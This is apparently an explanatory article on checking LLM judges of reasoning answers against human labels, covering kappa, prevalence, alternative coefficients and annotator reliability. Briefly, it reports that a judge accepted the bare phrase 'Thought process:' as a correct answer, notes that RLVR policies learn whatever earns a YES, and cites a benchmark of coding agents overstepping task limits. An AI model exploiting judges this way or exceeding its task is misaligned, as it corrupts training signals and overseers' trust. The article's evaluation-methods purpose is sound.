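# Agreement between LLM judges and human annotators on reasoning answers

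## What does an LLM judge of reasoning answers do, and why is it checked against people?

An LLM judge is a large language model that decides whether a text, usually another language model's output, is correct or good. For reasoning questions (problems in mathematics, science or logic that have a definite answer), the judge receives the question, a known correct answer, and a response from the model being tested. It returns YES if the response reaches the known answer and NO if it does not. Developers use these verdicts to score models on benchmarks and to reward models during training. Before relying on a judge, they usually compare its verdicts with those of people on a few hundred responses and report how closely the two agree.

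### One item, from question to verdict

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}

Here q is the question, a\* the reference answer and o the response. Because the judge is given the reference answer, it does not have to solve the problem, only check whether two expressions mean the same thing in the context of the question. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines nearly the same function, but with outputs of 1 and 0 instead of YES and NO, and with the question as an optional input.

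Suppose a model is asked, "You toss a fair coin twice. What is the probability of exactly one head?" The reference answer is 1/2. The model lists the four equally likely outcomes, notes that two of them contain exactly one head, and ends with "Therefore, the answer is 0.5". A program pastes the question, the response and the reference answer into a prompt for the judge. Zhao and colleagues' prompt instructs the judge to compare only the final answer with the reference, to ignore superficial differences of format, and to output NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The judge therefore has to find 0.5 at the end of the response and recognise that it equals 1/2. It outputs YES, which another program records as a 1. The prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) makes this comparison easier by listing 1/2 and 0.5 as an example of equivalent answers.

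The judge is supposed to grade little beyond the final answer. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), the prompt makes the reference answer authoritative, forbids the judge to dispute it, and allows a bare answer with no working. The answer-checking prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, goes further by accepting a correct final answer even if the explanation contains errors or the answer was a lucky guess. So if the model in the coin example had miscounted the outcomes but answered 0.5, the judge should have returned YES under these instructions. A judge that follows its instructions will be wrong whenever the reference answer is wrong.

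### Why not use a program, or people?

A rule-based checker can compare two answers without a language model. It extracts the final answer (often from a box that the answering model has to put around it), normalises it, and compares it with the reference as a string, a number or a symbolic expression. This works well for short answers in the expected format. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on four mathematics datasets and found that about 99% or more of the responses they accepted were correct. But the checkers also rejected some correct responses. Averaged over the datasets, they accepted between 86% and 93% of the correct responses, depending on the checker. On a dataset of general science questions, the range was 35% to 58%.

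Examples from Huang and colleagues show why fixed rules can miss equivalent answers. A checker needs rules for units to recognize that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer. π/4 and 45° are the same answer if the question asks for an angle. A program needs some algebra to establish that the binomial coefficient C(n, 4) equals n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Fixed rules are of very little use when the reference answer is a sentence or a paragraph of explanation.

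Much smaller differences also make these checkers fail. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is an error and nobody has to adjudicate it. The four checker configurations tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of a popular library, math-verify, accepted 1/2 but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Rewrites of fractions and decimals, as in the coin example, failed 19% of the time under one of the math-verify configurations and 25% of the time under a checker that compares strings.

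A language model can handle most of this. On VerifyBench, a public test of answer checking with human annotation, Zhao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67% for math-verify and 94% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. But the advantage depends on the model. On the harder version of the test, math-verify scored 76%, and six of the eighteen LLM judges scored lower, including two trained specifically to check answers. Some developers therefore combine the methods. Xu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, run the rules first and use a language model only when the rules reject a response.

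People could settle most of these cases, but not at the volume training requires. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the company DeepSeek, describes a training run of 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses. At one minute per response, grading them would take roughly 89,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work for one person. Hiring more people would not entirely solve the problem, because training cannot continue until they have graded the current batch. In the smaller runs of Huang and colleagues, a batch contained 8,192 responses.

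### Scoring a benchmark and rewarding a model

Developers use an LLM judge's verdicts to score benchmarks and to train models. A benchmark score is the share of a model's answers that the judge marks correct, while in training each verdict becomes the reward for one response. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a recipe that uses the same model-based checker for both.

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores each response with a separate model trained on people's preferences. RLVR instead checks whether the answer is right. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several responses to the same question, and a checker or judge gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. DeepSeek's algorithm,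 group relative policy optimisation, then computes an "advantage" for each response, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses receive a reward of 1, those two each have an advantage of about +1.7 and become more probable after the update, while the other six each have an advantage of about −0.6 and become less probable. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Nobody grades the intermediate steps, so the policy learns whatever raises its chance of a YES. DeepSeek computed these rewards with rules, and LLM judges are used when answers are too varied for rules to handle.

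### The ways a judge can be wrong

Any comparison between a judge and people starts from a table with four cells. The invented counts below describe 500 responses, of which people labelled 300 correct and 200 incorrect.

| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: YES | 282 | 8 (false positives) |
| Judge: NO | 18 (false negatives) | 192 |

The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the judge accepts, here 8 out of 200, or 4%. The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects, here 18 out of 300, or 6%. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in RLVR rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write the two rates as conditional probabilities, the chance of a reward given an incorrect response and the chance of no reward given a correct one. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the false negative rate (94% here),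 and precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct (282 out of 290, or 97%). Percent agreement is the share of all responses in the two unmarked cells, 474 out of 500, or 94.8%.

To interpret a reported rate, readers need to know what it is a share of. Xu and colleagues collected about 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and had two language models reassess them. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 from that group confirmed all but one. The 38.5% is the share of *rejected* responses that were correct, not the false negative rate defined above. In the invented table, that share would be 18 out of 210, or 8.6%. Calculating the false negative rate would also require the number of correct responses the checker had accepted.

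A judge's errors do more harm in training than in benchmark scoring. In the table, the judge accepts 290 responses, so the benchmark score would be 58%, compared with 60% under the human labels. The judge gets 26 verdicts wrong, but the score changes by only two points because wrong acceptances partly cancel wrong rejections. In training, the errors don't cancel in this way. Eight wrong responses are rewarded and 18 correct ones are not, and the policy changes accordingly.

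### Reliability, validity and the usual test

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The full stop in Xin's audit shows the difference. A program that rejects "1/2." when the reference is 1/2 will do so every time it runs, so it is perfectly reliable, but its verdict on this item is always wrong. An LLM judge can have the same defect. Zhao and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next word and so mostly gives the same verdict when rerun, but that verdict may still be wrong.

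Developers check a judge against people because evidence of its validity has to come from outside the judge. To show validity, they must also decide what the judge is meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi point out that taking "correct" to mean "has the right final answer" is a choice, because for someone who wants to reward valid reasoning, a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive.

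Researchers usually test a judge by sampling questions, having a model answer them, and asking one or more people to label each response correct or incorrect against the reference answer. They run the judge on the same responses and report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level). They often also report parsing success, the share of the judge's outputs from which a program could extract a verdict. Zhao and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, had a small open model answer them, and used the majority vote of five authors as the human label. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.90 with those labels, and all of its outputs could be parsed. Huang and colleagues had two people label 1,000 responses and found a kappa of 0.93 for GPT-4o. Other checks are smaller and don't report kappa. For example,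 *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares a rule-based method and an LLM judge with human judgement on 400 responses, and reports slightly higher precision for the rules and higher recall for the judge.

After finding a kappa of 0.93, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct labels for their whole evaluation set, so the accuracy of their figures for the failures of rule-based checkers depends on that agreement. Using a validated judge this way is reasonable, and the responses resembled the ones that people had labelled. Xin's figures do not depend on any judge, since the rewrites are equivalent by construction.

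A judge's high agreement with human annotators on one sample often does not carry over to other kinds of responses. A developer who cites a kappa of 0.9 usually wants to conclude that the judge will also be right about responses from a different model, or from a policy trained for thousands of steps to produce answers this judge accepts. But the false positive rate in a validation sample is an average over the wrong answers in that sample, which were mostly genuine attempts at the question. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a kappa of 0.88 with the human labels and perfect parsing success, yet it accepted the bare words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to most of the questions on each of the five benchmarks.

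## What does Cohen's kappa correct for, and what does it hide?

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is a program that always prints YES. The program agrees with the human labels on 95% of the responses without checking any of them. Percent agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often two raters would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that amount, so the program's kappa is zero.

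### The formula, worked on a published table

The definition is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement (the percent agreement written as a fraction), and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest excess possible. A kappa below 0 means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

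"Chance" has a narrow meaning here. Each rater keeps their overall rate of YES, but one rater's verdict on an item carries no information about the other's. If people mark a share h of the responses correct and the judge marks a share j correct, both will say YES on h × j of the items and both will say NO on (1 − h) × (1 − j). So

p_e = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j)

*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of university teaching notes, calculates the same number from counts by multiplying each row total by the matching column total and dividing by the grand total, as in a chi-squared test.

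The legal benchmark in *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides a real table to work with. It pairs questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations with the National Fire Agency's official replies. GPT-4o answered the questions and also judged each answer against the official reply. Two of the paper's authors graded answers by hand.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
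|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The observed agreement is 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%. The totals give the rest:

p_e = 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553

κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74

A judge that accepted 62.1% of the answers at random would have agreed with people 55.3% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with them 88.3% of the time, which is about three quarters of the way from 55.3% to full agreement. The paper reports a kappa of 0.88, but for agreement between the two human graders. That figure is easy to mistake for the judge's kappa because it is so close to the judge's 88.3% agreement.

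### Two kinds of error in one number

The kappa of 0.74 doesn't show which way this judge errs. People marked 72.0% of the model's answers correct and 28.0% incorrect. The judge rejected 10.8 percentage points of the correct answers, a false negative rate of 15%, and accepted 0.9 points of the incorrect ones, a false positive rate of about 3%. As a result, it scores the model at only 62.1%. Chae and colleagues traced many of the wrong rejections to short official replies. The judge tended to mark an answer down when it contained more specific detail than the official reply.

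Kappa is also symmetric between the two raters, so swapping the two kinds of disagreement doesn't change it. A second judge that accepted 10.8% of the answers against the human label and rejected only 0.9% against it would have the same agreement, p_e and kappa as the first. In this case, humans would mark 62.1% of the answers correct and the judge would mark 72%, giving a false positive rate of 28% (10.8 out of 37.9) and a false negative rate of 1.4%. On a benchmark, the two judges would misstate accuracy by the same amount in opposite directions. In RLVR, the second would be far more dangerous because it would reward more than a quarter of the policy's wrong answers, while the first would mostly withhold reward for correct ones.

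The first judge falls short mostly because it is stricter than the human annotators, and kappa cannot show that either. The judge accepts 62.1% of the answers and the annotators accept 72%, so they must disagree on at least 9.9%, even if the judge never accepts an answer the annotators reject. With those acceptance rates, its kappa could not have exceeded 0.78. Making the prompt less strict might therefore improve agreement more than switching to a stronger model.

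### The effect of prevalence

Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses in the sample. If a judge gives the right verdict on 95% of correct responses and 95% of incorrect ones, its percent agreement is 95% on any mix. But the agreement expected by chance, p_e, rises as one label becomes more common, so kappa falls.

| Prevalence (share of responses that are correct) | p_o | p_e | κ |
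|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.26 |

In the bottom row, 990 of 1,000 responses are correct and 10 are incorrect. The judge wrongly rejects about 50 of the 990 and rightly rejects nine or ten of the 10, so roughly five out of six of its rejections are mistakes. Its error rates are the same as in the top row, but in this sample a NO from the judge is poor evidence that people would say NO.

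*High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on this behaviour of kappa, warns that problems tend to start once one category makes up more than 60% of the items. That threshold is too cautious for a judge as accurate as this one. Its kappa falls by less than 0.01 at 60%, and the drop becomes serious only at around 90%.

This means a judge's kappa can fall because the model under test has improved. If an old model answered half of a benchmark correctly and its successor answers 95%, the kappa of the judge in the table drops from 0.90 to 0.63, even though the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes. For the same reason, kappas from an easy benchmark and a hard one are not directly comparable.

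Judges of rare events produce the most extreme kappa values. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep the limits of their task, and compares LLM judges with human annotators on several kinds of violation. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on violations in reading files, but −0.01 on damage to the environment and −0.02 on exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values mainly to the rarity of those violations. Two disagreements in 100 cases can be enough to make kappa negative. If people flag only one case, and the judge misses it and flags a different one, they agree on 98 cases, p_e is 0.9802, and kappa is −0.01.

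A similar gap appeared among human annotators in a study of legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students read GPT-5.4's analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases and marked whether each of four required steps was present. The students disagreed on only 11 of 240 items. Their agreement was 97%, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.14.

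### Is a low kappa a flaw or a warning?

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox, along with a second paradox in which raters who differ more in their overall rates get a higher kappa. Suppose people mark 60 of 100 responses correct, and two judges each agree with them on 60 responses. One judge accepts 70 responses and has a kappa of 0.13. The other accepts only 30, so its score for the model is much further from the human score, but its kappa is 0.26. Separating the correct and incorrect responses helps explain the difference. The first judge accepts 45 of the 60 correct responses and 25 of the 40 incorrect ones, so its verdict barely depends on correctness. The second accepts 25 of the 60 correct responses and only 5 of the 40 incorrect ones.

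Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin separated the two effects in 1993. They defined a prevalence index PI, the share of items where both raters say YES minus the share where both say NO, and a bias index BI, the difference between the raters' rates of YES. With these,

κ = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

A lopsided sample lowers kappa through PI, and a difference in strictness between raters raises it through BI. In the legal table, PI is 0.341 and the absolute value of BI is 0.099, which again gives a kappa of 0.74. Setting both indices to zero leaves 2p_o − 1, known as prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is only percent agreement on a different scale.

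In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, the statistician Kilem Gwet (2008) traced the paradoxes to their origin and proposed another coefficient, AC1. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, his objection is that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, even though raters made most of them by looking at the item rather than guessing. For two labels, AC1 replaces p_e with 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' rates of YES. This term is 0.5 in a balanced sample and shrinks towards zero as the sample becomes lopsided, whereas kappa's chance term grows. The 95% judge at 99% prevalence has an AC1 of 0.95.

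Researchers who validate LLM judges have no settled practice for reporting kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results because its validation sets are deliberately imbalanced, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) keeps kappa but reports raw agreement beside it, to distinguish inconsistent judging from an effect of imbalance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a clinical study of chatbot replies to users with psychosis, uses kappa because negative labels were expected to far outnumber positive ones. Its three judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the human consensus. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between percent agreement and kappa "kappa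 deflation", and treats it as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell the labels apart.

This last reading is the better one for validating a judge. At 99% prevalence, the program that always prints YES has a PABAK of 0.98 and an AC1 of 0.99, both higher than the values for the judge that is right 95% of the time on either label (0.90 and 0.95). Only kappa correctly ranks the judge above the program. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* contains a similar case, in which all the agreement falls in one cell of the table, kappa turns negative and AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. AC1 may be a good estimate of how often two careful raters will give the next item the same label. But a developer validating a judge wants to know whether it will notice a wrong response, and a sample with almost no wrong responses provides little evidence of that.

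Raina and colleagues attribute the law students' 0.14 to a known artefact of ratings that sit almost entirely at one end of the scale, and they are right that the students rarely disagreed. But their published figures also imply that the students rarely agreed on which steps were missing. Only 13 of the students' 720 labels were "absent", and these fell on 11 items. Two students agreed that a step was missing on two of those items, and all three never agreed on one. When one student marked a step absent, another student picked at random would have done the same about 15% of the time. The study gives good evidence that GPT-5.4 usually includes the required steps, but almost no evidence that the students can recognise a missing one.

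A low kappa in a lopsided sample doesn't prove that the judge is bad. If 99% of 500 responses are correct, only five are incorrect. Even if the judge rejected all five, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate would be 45%. Switching to another coefficient wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, so the developer would need to label more incorrect responses.

### Sampling error and the verbal scales

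Kappa is an estimate from a sample, and papers on judges often print it without an interval. An approximate standard error is

SE ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

where n is the number of responses, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With balanced classes and a kappa of 0.90, p_o is 0.95 and p_e is 0.5. The interval is then about ±0.04 for 500 responses and ±0.09 for 100. Lopsided samples widen it, because the denominator shrinks. At 95% prevalence, where the same judge has a kappa of 0.63, 500 responses give about ±0.14.

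Zhao and colleagues validated their judges on 500 questions and reported kappas of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either. With balanced classes, a gap of 0.02 would amount to five verdicts out of 500. Both judges graded the same responses, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference than the separate intervals suggest, but five verdicts would still be weak evidence for choosing one judge over the other.

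The formula treats p_e as known and the responses as independent. Responses to the same question are not independent, since a confusing reference answer can mislead the judge on all of them, so the interval should be wider than the formula gives. Resampling whole questions instead of single responses accounts for this dependence.

Many papers describe kappa values in words using the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, negative values are "poor", values from 0 to 0.20 are "slight", those up to 0.40 are "fair", those up to 0.60 are "moderate", those up to 0.80 are "substantial", and higher values are "almost perfect". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents it alongside Altman's 1991 version, which has the same cut-offs but labels the band just above zero "poor" and the top two bands "good" and "very good".

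Landis and Koch did not derive the boundaries from data, and they called them arbitrary. Joseph Fleiss later proposed different ones, labeling values above 0.75 "excellent" and those from 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good". The legal judge's agreement is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "fair to good" on Fleiss's. If its table covered 100 answers, the interval would run from 0.60 to 0.88, which is from the top of "moderate" to well into "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

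Prevalence alone can also move a judge from one band to another. The 95% judge is "almost perfect" at 50% prevalence, "substantial" at 95% and "fair" at 99%. Kappa also depends on the number of categories. In a simulation by Bakeman and colleagues, raters who were 85% accurate had a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.69 with ten. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends AC1 for lopsided data but warns against using the Landis and Koch bands to interpret it.

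*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* raises a more basic problem, which is that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. A judge with a kappa of 0.74 could be adequate for telling a strong model from a weak one but unusable for reporting an absolute score. The label "almost perfect" is particularly misleading for a training reward, because a judge with a kappa of 0.81 on a balanced sample still gets nearly one verdict in ten wrong.

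### Other coefficients

The main alternatives to kappa are closely related to it. For two labels, multiply the two cells of agreement together, multiply the two cells of disagreement together, and call the difference D. In the legal table D is 0.612 × 0.271 − 0.009 × 0.108 = 0.165. Then

κ = 2D / [h(1 − j) + j(1 − h)]

Matthews correlation coefficient = D / √(h(1 − h) × j(1 − j))

Youden's J = D / [h(1 − h)]

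All three are zero when the judge's verdict is unrelated to the human label. Each divides D by a different quantity, which determines how it is affected by prevalence and by the judge's strictness. The table also includes Scott's pi, which uses a different chance term from kappa, and balanced accuracy, which is Youden's J rescaled.

| | Legal judge | 95% judge, 50% prevalence | 95% judge, 99% prevalence | Always YES, 99% prevalence |
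|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.38 | undefined |
| Youden's J | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Scott's pi, from 1955, computes chance agreement from the average of the two raters' rates of YES, h and j, instead of using the rates separately. Its chance term exceeds kappa's by (h − j)²/2, so pi is never higher than kappa, and it is clearly lower only when one rater is much stricter than the other. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), one of the early systematic comparisons of LLM judges with people, used Cohen's kappa in its first version and Scott's pi in its final version. The final version argues that kappa adjusts for differences between the raters' average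 rates, which are part of what a validation should measure. One of its appendices defines pi correctly and another prints Cohen's formula under pi's name, though this makes little difference for judges about as strict as people, because the two coefficients are then nearly equal.

The study remains the standard demonstration that percent agreement is not enough. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven LLM judges and two string-matching programs graded the answers against reference lists. Most judges had high percent agreement with the human annotators, but some with more than 90% still gave scores over 10 points away from the human ones. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59, and it scored all nine models 6 to 26 points too high.

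Judges with a high pi made smaller scoring errors, but the errors were not negligible. Thakur and colleagues report that judges with a pi above 0.80 gave scores up to 5 points away from the human scores. Their score table contains a larger gap for Llama-3.1 70B, which had an average pi of 0.88 but gave one model 64.75% when people gave it 56.5%. A judge with a low pi could still rank models well. A program that only checks whether the response contains a reference answer had a pi of 0.64 and scored every model 10 to 22 points too low, but its ranking correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. The ranking from Llama-3 70B, which had a pi of 0.88, correlated at 0.93.

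Krippendorff's alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi for two raters who label every item, but it also handles more raters, missing labels and ordered scales. Pi and alpha suit raters of equal standing, such as several human annotators who each label part of a sample, and neither requires deciding which rater is right.

**Youden's J and balanced accuracy.** When the human label counts as the truth, the comparison no longer needs to be symmetric. Youden's J is the judge's recall, also called its true positive rate, minus its false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct responses and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for these measures from what benchmark developers want a judge to do, which is to compare models. If people would mark a share x of a model's responses correct,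 the judge will accept

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. For two models whose true scores differ by Δx, the judge will therefore measure a difference of (TPR − FPR) × Δx, or J × Δx. The legal judge has a J of 0.82, so it would show two models that people score 10 points apart as 8.2 points apart. (Solving the same equation for x corrects a benchmark score for judge error.) The equation also explains how the string-matching program could rank so well: if a judge's error rates are the same for every model and J is positive, the errors shift and compress the scores but keep their order.

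Collot and colleagues reject kappa for choosing judges because it falls with prevalence, as the 99% column shows, and because it corrects for chance agreement between two raters when one of them is supposed to be the truth. They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges for ranking five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 (an average of the F1 scores for the two labels), 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1, which combines precision and recall. The simulation did not include kappa or the Matthews coefficient, so the case against kappa rests on argument alone. It also drew each judge's two rates at random between 0 and 1, which makes half of the judges worse than guessing, and developers rarely choose among judges like that.

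The Matthews coefficient is the ordinary correlation between verdict and label. Unlike J, it takes into account that the random error in a measured score depends on how often the judge raises a flag. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses, while judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. J favours A, by 0.61 to 0.49, and kappa favours B, by 0.42 to 0.38. But A raises more flags, and dividing each judge's J by its random error gives almost the same result for both. With a limited number of responses, they would therefore detect a small difference between two models about equally well. The Matthews coefficient is also nearly equal, at 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B. It is a sensible choice when the sample has the same prevalence as the benchmark and the question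 is how informative the judge's verdicts are there. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of errors in image-reading models, reports it next to accuracy and kappa.

J weighs the two error rates equally, so a judge that accepts 15% of wrong responses and rejects no correct ones has the same J as a judge that rejects 15% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones. This difference matters when choosing a reward for RLVR. The argument for J also depends on the error rates staying the same from one model to the next, and Collot and colleagues note that this fails if a judge favours responses from its own family of models. They advise inspecting the full table alongside any single coefficient. Readers can compute every measure in this section from the table's four counts, which they can't recover from kappa alone, and publishing the counts takes little more space than publishing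 kappa.

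## Where do the human labels come from, and how far can they be trusted?

All of these measures, including kappa, treat the human label as correct, so their reliability depends on how accurate the labels are. If people mislabel a response, the measures penalize a judge that got it right and credit one that made the same mistake.

### Five authors and 500 responses

Zhao and colleagues describe their labelling in more detail than most. Their human study used 500 responses, 100 from each of five benchmarks, drawn from a larger set of 2,500. Three of the benchmarks cover mathematics, from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems, and two cover general subjects. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote all the responses, and five of the authors labelled the 500 independently. They checked each response step by step against the reference answer. They could use search engines to look up facts, constants and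 scientific identities, but not language models. If models had helped with the labelling, a judge's agreement with the labels would partly reflect how well models agree with each other.

A label needed at least three of the five votes. With only two possible labels, one always gets at least three, so the rule never excluded a response. A response on which the authors split 3–2 counts as much in the kappa as one on which they all agreed.

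The paper reports "high inter-annotator consistency" but gives no figure for it. Majority voting corrects only mistakes that most annotators don't share. Suppose each of the five authors mislabels 10% of the 500 responses. The majority label would be wrong on about four responses if their mistakes were independent, but on 50 if all five made the same mistakes. All five have doctoral-level backgrounds in computer science or statistics, so shared mistakes are more likely on the general questions, where reference answers are often long and need specialist knowledge. The number of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes would have shown how often the authors disagreed, though not how often they were wrong together.

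The authors had an interest in the result because they were also testing two judges of their own. But they compared every judge with the same labels, and a judge from earlier work agreed with those labels slightly more than either of theirs did. The labels also can't be very noisy. In a balanced sample, a judge with a kappa of 0.90 disagrees with the labels on about 25 of 500 responses, so the labels can contain more than 25 errors only if the judge makes some of the same ones.

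Another problem is that the annotators and the judges had different instructions. The judges were told to check only whether the final answer matches the reference, while the annotators verified the steps. The paper does not explain how the annotators labelled a response that reached the right answer through a faulty step.

### How closely annotators agree with each other

Some papers do report agreement between annotators. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied how models respond to mathematics problems that have no solution. Two authors and an LLM judge each labelled 100 responses. The two authors' kappa with each other was 0.96, and the judge's kappa with each of them was 0.94. In a balanced sample, these values correspond to two and three disagreements, so the judge agreed with each author almost as often as they agreed with each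 other.

The label in that study was whether the model treated the problem as solvable, which is easier to decide than whether an answer is correct. However, the paper defines the label as the model's dominant behaviour throughout its reasoning, while the judge's prompt defines it as the model's final position. A model that spends pages attempting a solution and then declares the problem impossible would get different labels under the two definitions. The high kappa shows that the annotators and the judge interpreted the task the same way, but not which definition they followed.

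*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on three tasks of different difficulty. In this benchmark, models answer questions about long PDF documents and must cite evidence. People and several LLM judges checked whether the final answer was right, whether the response stated the relevant facts, and whether the model had marked the right region of the page.

| Task | Agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) | Best judge's kappa with the human label |
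|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Facts | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Page region | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Alpha and kappa are different statistics, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, people agreed much less on facts and regions than on final answers, which suggests comparing a short answer with a reference is a fairly well-defined task. On all three tasks, the best judge agreed with the human label more closely than people agreed with each other.

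### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A judge can agree with the human labels more often than people agree with each other, because each label combines several people's votes and usually contains fewer mistakes than one person's answer. The first column compares individuals with each other, while the second compares the judge with the combined label.

Suppose three people label a balanced sample, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any given pair agrees when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of responses. The majority label is right on 97.2%.

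| Comparison | Percent agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 82.0% | 0.64 |
| A judge that is right 90% of the time, with the majority | 87.8% | 0.76 |
| A judge that is always right, with one person | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| A judge that is always right, with the majority | 97.2% | 0.94 |

The judge in the second row is as accurate as each person, yet its kappa is 0.76 and theirs is 0.64. Reporting these two numbers side by side would make the judge look better than the people. For a fair comparison, researchers can compare the judge with each person separately, or leave one person out and compare both the judge and that person with the rest.

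Agreement between people is still a useful benchmark. If two careful annotators have a kappa of 0.5, either the task is unclear or the annotators are unreliable, and a judge's high kappa with their majority label is not enough to show that the judge is reliable. The calculation also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. When they share a misconception, a judge with the same misconception will score higher than one that is right.

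### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items. For categorical labels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out.
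2. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's (ρ_f), and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's (ρ_h). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_f exceeds ρ_h − ε, using a paired t-test. The allowance ε reflects the cost of human labour. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
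4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the p-values for multiple testing.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

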